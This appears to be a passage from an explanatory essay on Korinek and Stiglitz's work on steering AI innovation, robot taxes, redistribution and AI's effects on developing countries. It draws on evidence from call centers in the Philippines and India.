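Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, are more skeptical of assistants. They ask whether a technology makes human expertise more valuable, and find that only technology that creates new tasks for people always does. Fiber-optic cables, for instance, gave electricians something new to learn and charge for. A robot that installs cables makes their existing skill worthless. An electric cable stripper lets them work faster but may not raise their pay, because faster work can lower the price of an installation. The same is true of a better cable stripper, so Acemoglu and colleagues see no general advantage in improving machines. They are looking at a single trade, where the price of the service can fall a lot, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz's result is about an economy that makes only one good.

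Acemoglu and colleagues use imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics to illustrate the problem. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines stop paying for trained mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics by improving their diagnoses and handling their paperwork, but it also lets beginners do work that only experienced mechanics could do before. A third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and few people have the skills, so hardly anyone loses.

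New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a statement to the US Senate, argued that every new job recombines abilities people already have, so machines with all those abilities would do the new jobs equally well. Acemoglu and colleagues reply in effect that AI is too unreliable to do this in most work, because an automated system has to be almost flawless, though a less reliable one can still be useful as an assistant. That is a good argument about current AI, but it gets weaker as reliability improves.

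### Replaceable workers and pleasant jobs

Companies may also choose technology that weakens their workers' bargaining position. In another model, specialized jobs make a company more productive, but a specialist is hard to replace and can demand more pay. The company therefore chooses less specialization than a government concerned about workers would. Korinek and Stiglitz give assembly lines and standardized fast-food kitchens as examples. Employers who face little competition for staff can also weaken workers' position through contracts that forbid them to join a rival or training that is useless elsewhere.

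In these cases steering could raise both productivity and wages, which makes it easier to defend than holding back useful machines. But workers with more bargaining power may supply less labor to keep their pay high, and specialists have more to lose if someone later automates their specialty.

Technology also changes what a job is like. Korinek and Stiglitz count the enjoyment, status and company that people get from work as part of workers' well-being, and find that firms ignore these when they choose technology. Their 2020 result depends on workers supplying the same amount of labor however unpleasant the job is, but an employer with a miserable workplace often has to pay more. In the 2025 version, people choose how much to work, and the tax formula still includes a term for the quality of work.

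The richer people are, the more it should matter whether a new technology makes work enjoyable, because an extra dollar matters less to them. If everyone received a basic income, the government should therefore care less about whether the technology raises wages and more about whether it makes work enjoyable. The same logic applies to intelligent assistants, which Korinek and Stiglitz worried could turn people who used to think for themselves into "robots" who follow instructions.

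### Who would do the steering

Korinek and Stiglitz had four groups of users in mind. Entrepreneurs could consider jobs when they decide what to build, just as many AI developers already give up some profit to avoid discriminatory systems. Unions and works councils could use their say over investment to oppose machines that managers want mainly because they are easier to manage than people. Agencies that fund AI research could consider its effect on workers. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests that they could require applicants to assess this effect. Governments could cut taxes on labor, which they tax more heavily than any other factor of production.

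The tax cut looks like the most practical of these, because nobody has to predict what a particular invention will do. But it would be expensive, since about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *The future of tax policy*). Replacing labor taxes with a consumption tax would remove only part of the burden, since workers would pay that tax when they spend their wages.

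The other policies on the list require some idea of an innovation's effects. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that the more fundamental an innovation is, the harder their policies are to apply. They answered that people have a sense of who will gain and lose from much innovation, and that innovators may know even when policymakers don't. A government could also promise to act later, once the effects are clear.

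Innovators would have a reason to mislead the government, though. If it subsidized technologies that assist workers and taxed those that replace them, every company would say its technology assisted workers. Experts also make honest mistakes, as Geoffrey Hinton did in his forecast about radiologists. The government could avoid relying on forecasts by waiting to see an innovation's effects, but companies would then have to trust a promise that a later government might have to keep. Economists would also have to separate the innovation's effects from everything else in the economy, which they have not yet done for AI's effect on young workers' jobs.

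Modern AI is even harder to classify, because the same model can assist one person and replace another. Stiglitz now uses "IA" (intelligence-assisting innovation) for both the kind of AI he wants and the way he uses AI in his own research. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, quotes him comparing it to "a team of research assistants, but faster". Such a tool could replace people hoping to be hired as research assistants.

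### When steering stops working

In the May 2025 version, Korinek and Stiglitz allowed the government to redistribute at a cost. Suppose giving a worker $1 costs everyone else $1.50, because taxes discourage investment and transfers cost money to administer. An innovation that raises the worker's wage by $1 is worth having even if it costs other people $1.40. If transfers wasted nothing, it would be better to keep the more productive technology and send the worker a check. Steering is therefore most useful in countries with inefficient safety nets.

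They also argue that the case for steering at first gets stronger as technology makes labor less valuable, because workers become poorer and the government has to redistribute more money, at a rising cost. But steering helps workers only through their wages, so it helps them less as wages fall. A 10% raise is worth $4,000 to someone who earns $40,000 but $400 to someone who earns $4,000. Beyond some threshold, the government should therefore steer less and redistribute more. In the 2026 abstract, Korinek and Stiglitz add that steering should then increasingly aim at human well-being instead of labor productivity.

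This is the most important change to the argument. In the 2020 model, a government steered innovation because it couldn't redistribute. The revision treats steering mainly as a policy for the period before labor loses most of its value, which could be short if AI advances fast enough. The threshold is hard to locate in advance because it depends on the cost of redistribution in an economy that doesn't exist yet.

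### Taxing robots

The revised paper's analysis of a robot tax shows this shift with a single policy. Firms buy robots that do the same work as people until the wage equals the price of a robot, so a tax on robots also holds up wages. The government gives the revenue to workers. Take the economy from the 2017 example, with 100 units of capital and 100 workers. For a government that cares only about workers, the best taxes are:

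| Cost of a robot | Tax per robot | Robots | Wages | Tax revenue | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.417 | none | 44 | 41.7 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 0.417 | 0.083 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | none | 2,400 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 525 | 20 | 52.5 | 72.5 |

If robots are only slightly cheaper than people, the best tax keeps robots out entirely and restores the old wage. If they are much cheaper, a ban would leave workers with 50, and workers do better by allowing robots and living mostly on the tax revenue. But this tax halves output, from 500 to 250. Capital owners lose 125 while workers gain 62.5, so the tax is a very wasteful way to redistribute.

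Korinek gave different advice in a January 2026 paper with Lockwood. They oppose taxing robots or computing power in the near term, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would instead tax the services that robots sell to consumers, and reserve robot taxes for a much later stage, when autonomous AI systems dominate the economy. They say they leave out the use of taxes to steer innovation, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. A government has little reason to tax robots if it can tax consumption and redistribute the revenue efficiently, but if it can't, a modest robot tax may be justified despite the lost output.

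### Preparing to redistribute

Given this uncertainty, Korinek recommends steering innovation now while building the system for redistribution. In his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he describes steering as a way to gain time. He proposes a Seed Universal Income, a payment to everyone that would grow automatically with non-labor income.

Korinek had explained the idea to the Senate in 2023. He argued that a full basic income would be a poor use of money today because existing programs cost less and direct help to the people who need it. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost roughly $4 trillion a year. A token payment would put a payment system in place, which takes time, and the government could also use that system to send money during a natural disaster or a recession.

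The automatic increase is the most valuable part, because Congress might otherwise argue for years while people lost their incomes. It is also the hardest part to design, because income from capital can rise in a stock-market boom unrelated to AI, and the payments would need a source of revenue that grows with them.

Stiglitz worries more about whether the government will be able to act. In March 2026 he told Gioino that the "tech bros" who promote AI are also pushing for smaller government, which undermines the institutions that could help workers move to new jobs. He also fears that economic inequality will turn into political inequality. If he is right, waiting won't make steering or redistribution easier, because the people who gain most from AI will have more power to block both.

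## AI and developing countries: the 2021 paper

In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz argued that AI could make whole countries poorer while making the world richer, because compensation and steering both need a government that answers to the losers as well as the winners, and no such government exists when they live in different countries. If AI enriches Californians and lowers the wages of garment workers in Bangladesh, the United States can tax its own AI companies but has little reason to send the money to Bangladesh, and Bangladesh can't tax profits those companies earn elsewhere.

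### How a whole country can lose

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partners would. For many poor countries, these goods are natural resources, such as oil, or products that take a lot of cheap labor, such as clothing. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. If 100 shirts used to buy 10 tonnes of wheat and now buy only 7, the terms of trade have fallen by 30%, and the country is poorer even though its workers are as productive as before.

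In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the world produces

Y = K^a × L^(1 − a)

K is capital, which here includes people's skills, and L is unskilled labor. Capital receives the fraction a of world income and labor receives the rest. A poor country exports only the products of its unskilled labor. An innovation raises a, so capital takes over some of the tasks workers used to do.

The result depends on k, the amount of capital per worker in the world. Firms adopt the innovation if k is above 1, because replacing workers pays only when capital is plentiful enough. Output then rises, which pushes wages up, but labor gets a smaller share of it, which pushes them down. Wages fall if

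k < e^(1/(1 − a))

When a is 0.4, this limit is about 5.3. The table shows what happens to countries with different amounts of capital when a rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Country's capital per worker | Change in income if k = 2 | Change in income if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11% | +5% |
| A quarter of the world average | −4% | +12% |
| The world average | +7% | +26% |
| Twice the world average | +15% | +35% |

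If k is 2, every country with less than about 47% of the world's average capital per worker loses. The owners of capital could compensate every worker in the world and still keep more than half of their gain, but nobody can make them pay. If k is 10, even the poorest country gains, though it falls further behind the others.

A k of 2 means twice as much capital per worker as firms need for the new technology to break even. Automation is therefore most likely to hurt workers when the machines are barely worth installing, since these take over tasks without adding much output. Korinek and Stiglitz didn't estimate k for the real world, so their model shows that a country can lose but not how likely that is. The harmful range of k may be wide, though, because unskilled labor probably receives much less than the 60% of income in this example. At 30%, the limit rises from 5.3 to 28. Each round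 of automation also lowers labor's share, which makes the next round more likely to hurt.

The same reasoning applies to countries that export natural resources. If AI helps firms use less oil, oil exporters lose unless oil is so scarce that the rise in world output makes up for their smaller share of it. In the model, if resources receive 40% of income, they would have to be about 12 times scarcer than the level at which firms start to economize on them for exporters to avoid a loss. Exporters of the metals used in batteries and microchips may do better. Korinek and Stiglitz conceded that data centers use a lot of energy, but expected AI to reduce demand for energy and resources overall.

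In *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (June 2021), Korinek, Martin Schindler and Stiglitz presented the argument to readers at the International Monetary Fund, where Schindler worked. They left out the equations and added data from rich countries. For example, they cited an estimate that computers might explain nearly two thirds of the shift in American demand toward college graduates from the 1970s to the 1990s. This is good evidence that technology can favor one group of workers over another, but it doesn't show that technology has made an entire country worse off.

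### When capital catches up

These losses may be temporary, because wages recover as people build more capital, as in the 2017 model. In the example with k at 2, capital per worker would eventually rise to about 3.6, and wages would end up 20% higher than before the innovation. Caselli and Manning argue that labor always gains in the long run if capital is the only other factor and its return goes back to its old level.

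As in the 2017 paper, labor may still lose if production also needs something scarce, such as land, oil or workers with rare skills. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, and unskilled workers and a scarce resource receive 30% each. If capital's share rises to 50% and unskilled workers' share falls to 20%, their wages first fall by 29%. After the capital stock has adjusted, their wages are still 4% below their starting level, while the owners of the scarce resource earn 44% more.

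The long-run loss occurs only under fairly strong assumptions. If only 10% of income goes to the scarce resource and 50% goes to unskilled workers, wages end up 15% higher. But a poor country might wait decades for that gain, and people living close to subsistence can't borrow against wages their children may earn. Korinek and Stiglitz worried most about a crowded country that exports manufactured goods and imports its food, because its people could go hungry if export wages fell far enough.

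### Profits, knowledge and access

Korinek and Stiglitz thought the competition assumed in the model so far was a poor description of an AI economy. A company spends a great deal to develop an AI system but very little to serve one more customer, so a few companies can supply the whole world. Their users provide data that improve the product, which makes it harder for newcomers to compete. AI researchers also tend to cluster in a few places. Korinek and Stiglitz feared that this would produce "superstar countries", probably the United States and China, that collect nearly all the profits.

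They also expected poor countries to have more trouble learning the technology. Governments paid for much of the research behind earlier inventions and let anyone use it, but private companies now do much of the work on AI and keep part of it secret. Korinek and colleagues added in the IMF paper that the gap could keep growing even if a competitor stole a leader's algorithms, because the leader would go on improving them with its users' data.

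The evidence since then is mixed. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" were using generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14% in the "Global South", and that the gap had widened during the year. But companies have given away more of the technology than Korinek and Stiglitz expected. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published capable models that anyone can download and adapt. This weakens the argument about secret knowledge more than the argument about profits, since running a large model still requires expensive chips and reliable electricity.

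### Growth through manufactured exports

South Korea rejected advice to specialize in rice and chose manufacturing, reasoning that nobody had ever become rich by growing rice. Like other East Asian countries, it began with simple goods made by cheap labor and moved on to more complex ones. Exports brought jobs, tax revenue and foreign currency, and its companies learned by making them.

Korinek and Stiglitz thought that poorer countries could no longer rely on this path alone. Work that companies can move to distant factories is often routine enough for machines to do, so automation might bring production back to rich countries. They cited the economist Marius Faber, who found that robots in the United States had reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to them.

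A broad return of manufacturing is hard to see so far. American factory employment fell in 2025 despite steep new tariffs, and Vietnam exported more to the United States than in 2024. Neither fact is conclusive, because a highly automated factory creates few jobs, and companies may have moved orders to Vietnam mainly to avoid higher tariffs on China.

Korinek and Stiglitz also expected COVID-19 to speed up automation, because the risk of infection made it costlier to have people work close together. They predicted that the new technologies would "reduce the demand for labor worldwide for some time to come". In the IMF paper, they kept this prediction and suggested that companies might also get better at automating.

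Korinek and Stiglitz may have been right about the speed of automation. According to *A survey of AI ethics in business literature*, which covers publications from 2000 to 2021, lockdowns accelerated the spread of software that does routine office work. Evidence of a lasting fall in labor demand is much harder to find. By 2022 American employers were reporting record numbers of vacancies, and unemployment had returned to near its pre-pandemic level. Government spending and the reopening of the economy could have hidden some effect of automation, but that effect can't have been large enough to dominate the labor market in those years.

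### Call centers

In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that developing countries could partly replace manufactured exports with services such as call centers. They warned, however, that services a company can outsource may also be easier to automate. Call centers are now one of the best places to look for evidence of the harm they feared.

The damage is small so far. The Philippine outsourcing industry, most of which is call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Call centers and related services added about 60,000 workers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. He also points to falling unemployment in India and the Philippines since 2021 (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S.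 companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, 2026). This is weak evidence because 2021 was a pandemic year and outsourcing employs only about one in 25 Filipino workers.

The outlook is worse than the current figures. In July 2026 the industry's association cut its 2028 jobs target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, so employment could fall below its 2025 level. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes this as growth without jobs and attributes it partly to automation. But the association also cut its revenue target, from $59 billion to between $43.3 and $50.5 billion (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Both targets fell by roughly 14 to 27%, so the association now expects a smaller industry than it did before, but with about as many workers per dollar of revenue.

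AI could still be the cause, since companies can lose contracts to it or have to lower their prices. American politics could also be a cause, since a bill in Congress aims to keep call centers in the United States. The Straits Times noted that clients might postpone expansion abroad before any new rule takes effect. Employment totals may also not show all the lost work, because Philippine employers can place workers on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that one American company did this to at least 1,500 people.

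India's software and IT companies are under more visible pressure. The credit-rating firm Crisil expects two years of weak growth as clients use AI to renegotiate contracts, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). IANS's *Indian IT sector’s revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026) reports a more optimistic forecast of steady 6% revenue growth. In November the industry body Nasscom warned that AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance and call centers, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

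### What poor countries could do themselves

Governments of poor countries find it hard to tax and redistribute, partly because so many people work off the books. Digital platforms may help a little, because a ride-hailing app records nearly everything a driver earns, which tax inspectors could not track when taxi passengers paid in cash.

Korinek and Stiglitz put more weight on public spending that creates jobs for unskilled workers, such as building roads or caring for the old. Such spending raises wages, and the poor can also benefit from what the workers build or provide. This seems to suit poor countries better than the innovation taxes of the 2020 paper, since a small country has almost no influence over what companies in California invent. But it can choose which inventions to adopt, and the authors suggested favoring those that need more workers.

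In agriculture, AI could advise farmers on their own soil, crops and weather, and online markets could get them a better price than the local middleman offers. Governments would have to adapt the advice to local conditions, much as the American government once sent experts to farms. In services, Korinek and Stiglitz suggested tourism, medical care for foreigners and labeling images for AI companies. They doubted that selling data would make up for much of the lost income.

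Korinek and Stiglitz thought a basic income should wait until labor is truly redundant, and that governments should create jobs until then. They also challenged supporters of a universal basic income to include everyone in the world. Paying everyone a dollar a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, more than ten times what rich countries spend on foreign aid. In the IMF paper, Korinek and colleagues placed a global basic income "in the realm of fantasy", but saw a case for national trials now.

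### Rules that cross borders

Stopping multinationals from moving profits to low-tax countries requires international agreement. Companies can move profits by adjusting the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. Korinek and Stiglitz proposed dividing each company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. They warned that a formula based only on sales might disadvantage poor countries, whose residents buy less. They also supported a global minimum tax on multinationals.

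In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals, and many began to apply it in 2024. After pressure from the US government, they agreed in January 2026 to exempt American companies from the tax's main cross-border rules. A poor country can still tax the profits these companies report within its borders, but an AI company may serve customers there from abroad and report no local profit. A separate plan to give countries a share of profits earned this way has stalled.

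The United States shares in the profits of its technology companies, so it has less reason to use competition policy to stop them from overcharging foreigners. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, as European countries have done through the European Union. They also wanted poor countries to be able to use patented inventions sooner, since inventors earn most of their money in rich countries. For AI, where patents matter less, they proposed making companies disclose certain key algorithms. They also warned that trade agreements were locking in data rules that favor the technology giants.

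Rich countries also influence which technologies reach everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz drew on the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that immigration limits keep unskilled wages high in rich countries, which gives companies too much incentive to automate unskilled work. A company that develops a self-checkout machine for stores in Ohio can then sell it in countries where cashiers earn little and badly need the work. More immigration would reduce this incentive, but the IMF paper acknowledged that it could also lower some wages in rich countries.

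### The case that AI helps poor countries catch up

Poor countries are short of doctors, engineers and experienced managers, who take decades to train. AI could supply some of that expertise almost immediately. Serving one more user costs little, which concentrates profits but also makes it possible to offer a good AI tutor or medical adviser to a village that could never afford a human one. The villagers could be much better off even if all the profits went to California.

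Some evidence for this comes from the workplace. In a study of customer support published in 2025, AI assistance raised the number of problems that workers solved per hour by 15%, and less experienced workers gained the most. Many of the workers were in the Philippines. New technologies also reach poor countries faster than they used to. According to research that Korinek and colleagues cite, the average delay fell from more than a century for steamships to about a decade for the internet, but they feared AI would reverse the trend.

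AI might even improve poor countries' terms of trade, since it has so far been better at desk work than at manual labor. Poor countries buy a lot of professional expertise from abroad or go without it. If AI makes that expertise cheap while people still have to sew shirts and pick coffee, these countries will be able to buy more software and medical advice for each shirt they export.

This is a strong argument for the next several years, but it depends on competition keeping AI cheap and on people having electricity and an internet connection. It also gets weaker once robots can sew. Until then, India and the Philippines, which export office work, may be more at risk from AI than Bangladesh.
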